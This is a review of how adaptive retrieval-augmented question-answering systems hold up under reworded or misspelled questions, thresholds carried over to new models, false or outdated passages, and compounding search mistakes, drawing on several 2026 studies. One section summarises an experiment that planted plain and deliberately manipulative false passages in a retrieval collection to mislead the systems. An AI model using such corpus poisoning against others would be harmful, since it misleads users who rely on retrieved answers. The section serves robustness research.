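A pilot on a sample of questions predicts a system's performance only while the users, the model and the documents stay the same. But users word their questions differently, developers replace models and documents go out of date. Systems that search repeatedly have a further problem, because each search depends on what the model concluded from earlier ones.

### The same question in different words

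In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from each of six test sets and made six new versions of each question. GPT-5-mini did most of the rewording, and a program added the spelling errors. One question asked for the child of the director of the 1996 film *Mukhyamantri*.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Casual | "Yo, quick one — who's the kid of the director behind the 1996 flick Mukhyamantri?" |
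| Hard to read | "By whom is the progeny of the director of Mukhyamantri (1996 Film) constituted?" |
| Statement | "I want to know who is the child of the director…" |
| Command | "Name the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri" |
| Misspelled | "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri" |
| Ungrammatical | "Who are the childs of the director from film Mukhyamantri 1996?" |

Twelve volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, also rewrote 100 questions from each set, producing two versions of each.

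The experiment compared one-pass retrieval with DRAGIN and Search-o1. DRAGIN searches when the model is unsure of a word that later words depend on, while in Search-o1 the model writes its own searches. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer, averaged over the six test sets.

| Model and method | Original | Command | Misspelled | Rewritten by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
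| Llama 3.1 8B, one-pass | 36.9 | 36.1 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DRAGIN | 38.8 | 36.4 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-o1 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| QwQ-32B, one-pass | 33.5 | 31.2 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| QwQ-32B, DRAGIN | 32.7 | 32.4 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| QwQ-32B, Search-o1 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 46.0 |

Spelling errors and human rewrites lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points, while turning a question into a command made little difference. One-pass retrieval has the same weakness in Jang and colleagues' results, although they present it as a weakness of adaptive retrieval. With Llama, one-pass retrieval lost as much accuracy as DRAGIN and more than twice as much as Search-o1.

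The drop in accuracy from human rewrites is probably overstated. The instructions allowed volunteers to lose or add information, and some rewrites ask a different question. For example, one original question asks which of two films had the earlier-born director. The rewrite begins "Who was born first", so a model could correctly name the director and still be marked wrong because the reference answer is a film. Volunteers also rewrote only a fifth of the questions, but accuracy fell on most test sets even when the comparison used the same questions.

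Search-o1 on QwQ still scored lower on misspelled and rewritten questions when it used Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings instead of words. It scored 59.2 percent on the original 2WikiMultihopQA questions, 45.8 on the misspelled ones and 43.4 on the human rewrites.

### Why rewording changes the decision to search

Rewording also changed how much work the systems did for each question. Jang and colleagues measured the change in the number of calls as a share of the original number, so going from four searches to either one or seven counts as 75 percent. These are the average changes caused by spelling errors:

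| Test set and model | DRAGIN, searches | DRAGIN, model calls | Search-o1, searches | Search-o1, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 42% | 10% | 6% |
| SQuAD, QwQ-32B | 50% | 49% | 36% | 25% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 109% | 50% | 48% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, QwQ-32B | 57% | 57% | 79% | 105% |

A developer who monitors only the average number of searches could miss this, because increases on some questions cancel out decreases on others. DRAGIN, running on QwQ with the Contriever retriever, averaged 2.24 searches per 2WikiMultihopQA question with the original wording and 2.23 with spelling errors. Some of the variation in individual questions may be due to chance, since the models generated text with some randomness.

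For up to 55 percent of questions, at least one of the two human rewrites reversed the decision whether to search. This is higher than the rate for a single rewrite because it counts a reversal by either one. For example, if each rewrite independently reversed the decision a third of the time, at least one would do so for about 55 percent of questions. Randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't explain the reversals, because the rate on SQuAD was still 44.6 percent when the model always chose its most probable word.

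A trigger like DRAGIN's measures how sure the model is of the words it writes, which only indirectly shows whether it knows a fact. Rewording the question can change the reply and its scores. Suppose the most doubtful word scores 0.58 after the original question and 0.63 after a casual version (invented numbers). With the threshold at 0.6, as in this experiment, the system searches only for the casual version, even though the model knows the same amount in both cases. Search-o1 has no threshold, but its model decides whether to write a query by predicting the next word from the text so far, which includes the user's wording.

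Skipping a search the model needed hurts accuracy more than running an unnecessary one. Spelling errors raised the share of such skipped searches to as much as 9.4 percent. On Natural Questions with QwQ, retrieval made somewhat more answers wrong when people had rewritten the question, especially if the rewrite contained grammatical errors. Retrieval helped relatively often with statements and commands.

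Jang and colleagues don't test a remedy. An obvious one is to have a model first restate each question in plain, correctly spelled language. This would take one extra model call and should help one-pass retrieval as much as adaptive retrieval. Rowen instead uses the sensitivity to wording, by treating conflicting answers to rephrased questions as a reason to search.

### A threshold on another model or dataset

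*AB-RAG* shows that the same confidence threshold can work very differently for different models and questions. The system answers from five passages and estimates its confidence. If the estimate is below the threshold τ, it adds five more passages and answers again, for at most three rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds and the exact-match score for 200 questions from each dataset.

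| τ | Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 rounds, 32.5% | 1.00 rounds, 35.5% | 1.00 rounds, 34.5% |
| 0.45 | 1.14 rounds, 32.5% | 1.30 rounds, 37.0% | 1.02 rounds, 34.5% |
| 0.60 | 1.36 rounds, 33.0% | 1.81 rounds, 40.0% | 1.09 rounds, 34.5% |
| 0.75 | 1.98 rounds, 34.5% | 2.42 rounds, 40.0% | 1.18 rounds, 34.0% |
| 0.90 | 2.61 rounds, 35.5% | 2.88 rounds, 40.0% | 1.27 rounds, 33.5% |

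Claude's accuracy on HotpotQA kept improving as the threshold τ increased. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose until τ reached 0.60, and the extra rounds beyond that did not help. The small Qwen model gained nothing from more passages and did slightly worse at the top of the range. These differences are small, since 3 points on HotpotQA is six questions and Qwen's 1-point loss is two. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend 6 or 7 points either way, so these patterns are tentative.

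There is also a problem with the thresholds themselves. *AB-RAG* defines confidence as:

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread

For Qwen, certainty is the average token probability. Claude's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so for Claude it is the share of three sampled answers that agree. Similarity compares the answer with the passages, and spread is the variance of the passages' relevance scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. That variance can't exceed 0.25, so confidence can't exceed about 0.81. At τ = 0.90, every question should have taken all three rounds, but the averages are between 1.27 and 2.88 rounds. The experiment evidently used a different formula, so its thresholds aren't safe to copy.

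Even with a consistent formula, the same threshold would mean different things for the two models. At 0.60, Claude could stop only if all three samples agreed, while Qwen would need an average token probability between 0.70 and 0.86, depending on the other two terms. Certainty also predicted correctness better for Claude than for Qwen. When *AB-RAG* tested certainty alone, its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.77 for Claude on HotpotQA and 0.61 for Qwen.

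Putting all scores on the same scale would not be enough, because the best threshold also depends on the retriever. Suppose a model is right half the time when its confidence is 0.6. If retrieval corrects 60 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of its right ones, searching at that confidence raises accuracy by

0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

or 25 points. With a worse collection that corrects 20 percent and spoils 30 percent, searching lowers accuracy by 5 points. The model and its confidence are the same in both cases, but the threshold should be above 0.6 in the first and below it in the second.

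One remedy, used by TARG, is to set the threshold so that a chosen share of sample questions triggers a search. This adjusts for the scale of a new model's scores but not for how much the retriever helps. Adjusting for both requires questions with known answers from the new setting. Without such tuning, the average loss can be small while the loss on one dataset is larger, as happened with TriviaQA in the 35-method comparison.

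A confidence threshold that works for one model can fail on another. One-pass retrieval avoids this problem because it has no threshold, although the best number of passages may also depend on the model. Trained components can also fail to transfer. Self-RAG did worse than one-pass retrieval on a model that lacked Self-RAG's special training, and corrective RAG's grader gave no clear rating for most science questions.

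### Passages that are false or out of date

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested what happens when one passage on the right subject gives a wrong answer. Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the retriever's top ten results included a passage with the right answer, then added one false passage to the collection. A system that retrieved the false passage therefore usually had both the right answer and a wrong one to choose from. All the systems used GPT-5-mini.

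In one-pass retrieval, the model read ten passages once. A search agent could search again with new queries and open individual documents. A debate system gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies argued about the answer. A recursive language model wrote code to sort through about 2,600 passages and called itself on parts of them.

The false passage came in two versions, one plain, like an ordinary mistake in an encyclopedia, and one deliberately manipulative. The last two columns of the table show how often it misled each system. They cover only questions that the system had answered correctly without the passage and for which it retrieved the passage.

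| System | Accuracy without the false passage | Misled by the plain version | Misled by the manipulative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Search agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

One-pass retrieval is the easiest of these methods to mislead. The search agent was much harder to mislead, perhaps because it could look for other sources that confirmed or contradicted a claim. But it may also have relied more on what the model already knew, which Korn acknowledges could affect the results. The recursive model had the advantage of reading far more true passages, so its score can't show whether its way of reading them helped.

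Considering each passage separately didn't solve the problem. The plain version misled the debate system almost as often as it misled one-pass retrieval, and the debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even when there was no false passage. Korn's version of the debate system differed from the original, which may partly explain these results.

The experiment didn't include a passage grader like corrective RAG's, but one probably wouldn't help, because a false passage can still be relevant to the question and support an answer. Corrective RAG could even make the result worse if it accepted the false passage and skipped a web search that might have found a correct source.

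Even the systems that were not misled by the false passage seldom told the user about the conflict. With the manipulative version, the agent gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent for one-pass retrieval. The true rates are probably about half as high, because the model that judged the responses reported such warnings about twice as often as people did.

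Outdated documents did less damage in a test by Xie and colleagues, who gave six models a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of one from 2025. Average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4 to 71.1 percent, presumably because few answers had changed. The share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 50.2 to 47.9 percent, and the cost per correct response rose by 23 percent.

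A noisy collection of web pages without Wikipedia raised resource use much more, to 3.6 times the original, while accuracy fell to 70.1 percent. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that models search more when the results are poor. But their measure of resource use also counts the text that models read, so longer pages could explain part of the increase.

One attempted remedy for unanswerable questions was to add ten artificial documents per question to the collection, stating that the question couldn't be answered. The models then correctly declined to answer 53.8 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by half a point. The effect may have been small because the retriever ranked the new documents too low or because the many ordinary passages outweighed them.

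### An early mistake that steers later searches

A system that searches several times can correct a bad first query, but it can also build on the mistake. If a model names the wrong person, its next query will probably be about that person, and the results may be accurate but useless. Each result then makes the wrong name more prominent in the text the model uses to write its next query.

The question about the directors of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years* shows how this happens. QwQ's first two searches were almost identical for the original question and the human rewrite. On the third search, QwQ looked for the *Harvest* director's birth year when given the original, but searched for the director's name again when given the rewrite and found no useful evidence. Its fourth search after the rewrite was for a Korean film director, although *Harvest*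 is Ethiopian. With the original wording, QwQ also searched for the wrong person on its fourth query, Giuliano Carnimeo, who directed neither film.

Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the human rewrites. The less a model's queries resembled those it wrote for the original question, the more often the results lacked the necessary evidence. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.35. Missing evidence was associated with lower accuracy, but only weakly (−0.20), so most of the accuracy loss must have other causes.

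*NoteVQA* (2026) measures how repeated searching affects a large Qwen model, which reads both images and text, on 252 real-life questions from online communities. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers (13.1 percent of the questions) and spoiled 28 right ones (11.1 percent), a net gain of five. The model often settled on a wrong hypothesis early and then searched for evidence to support it rather than evidence against it. Some answers would probably have changed between two runs even without searching, so searching may not have caused all 28 losses.

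The model searched about as often when searching corrected its answer (6.91 times on average) as when searching made a correct answer wrong (7.11 times). A limit on searches would therefore have cut off both kinds of attempt.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean, also describes models that chose a candidate too early, searched only for material about it and assumed it met conditions they hadn't checked. For one question, a model should have identified a television drama before looking for its soundtrack, but it started from the lyrics and stuck with the wrong title.

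Some agents recover from a poor start. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) tested agents on questions about when events happened. In about 32 percent of successful cases, the agent found the first key fact only in the second half of the search. The paper treats this as proof of self-correction. However, a late discovery may just mean that the question took many steps, and successful cases alone can't show how many bad starts ended in failure.

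According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), five of six agents failed mostly because they never found the decisive documents, and the cause was usually their queries rather than the retriever. The paper recommends that an agent start from a new hypothesis if it never reached the right topic, and make its final query more precise if it came close. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that successful agents followed a failed search with a substantially different query rather than a slight rewording. Neither finding shows how much accuracy would improve if developers made agents search this way, since better agents may simply write better queries.

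One-pass retrieval can't make an early mistake worse by searching again. It also has no chance to correct one.

### Stopping too soon or not at all

A loop that stops when the model is confident will stop too soon if the model is confidently wrong. This happened with Qwen in *AB-RAG*. Its final confidence reached the 0.60 threshold on 199 of 200 answers, but only 34.7 percent of those matched the reference answer. Most questions took a single round, so there were few chances to correct mistakes.

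Agents can also stop searching too soon. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 48.2 percent of the errors by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, were refusals to answer, which the paper attributes to abandoning the search too early. Refusals made up only 12.6 percent of errors across all the agents. Stronger models more often found the right page but misread it.

The opposite failure occurs when no available passage can make the model confident. Claude's confidence stayed below 0.60 on 61 of the 200 TriviaQA questions after all three rounds, and none of those answers matched the reference. Those questions used 183 of the test's roughly 362 rounds, or about half. Without a limit on rounds, the system might have kept going indefinitely.

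A fixed limit prevents endless searching but leaves open what the system should do when it reaches the limit. *AB-RAG* suggests declining to answer if confidence is still low. On TriviaQA, this would have raised Claude's accuracy on the questions it answered from 40.0 to 57.6 percent without losing any answer scored as correct. This result looks unusually good. With a confidence score that separated right answers from wrong ones less cleanly, the system would also discard some right answers.

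It is hard to tell when an agent has enough evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, between 57.9 and 74.0 percent of the search episodes after an agent first found a decisive document added no new evidence. *Let the Agent Search* interprets continued searching after an early discovery as checking the answer and collecting the remaining facts. Searches that add no new evidence may therefore not be wasted, since an agent can't be sure that a source is reliable until it has compared it with others. Korn's results suggest that comparing sources helps when a collection contains false passages, so a strict penalty for redundant searches could make an agent easier to mislead.

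To handle unanswerable questions, Xie and colleagues told the models that declining was an acceptable response, which reduced the cost per correct response by 24 percent. Having the models first judge whether a question could be answered reduced it by 9 percent, with almost the same effect on accuracy and refusals. The models still tried to answer about 40 percent of the questions that had no answer.
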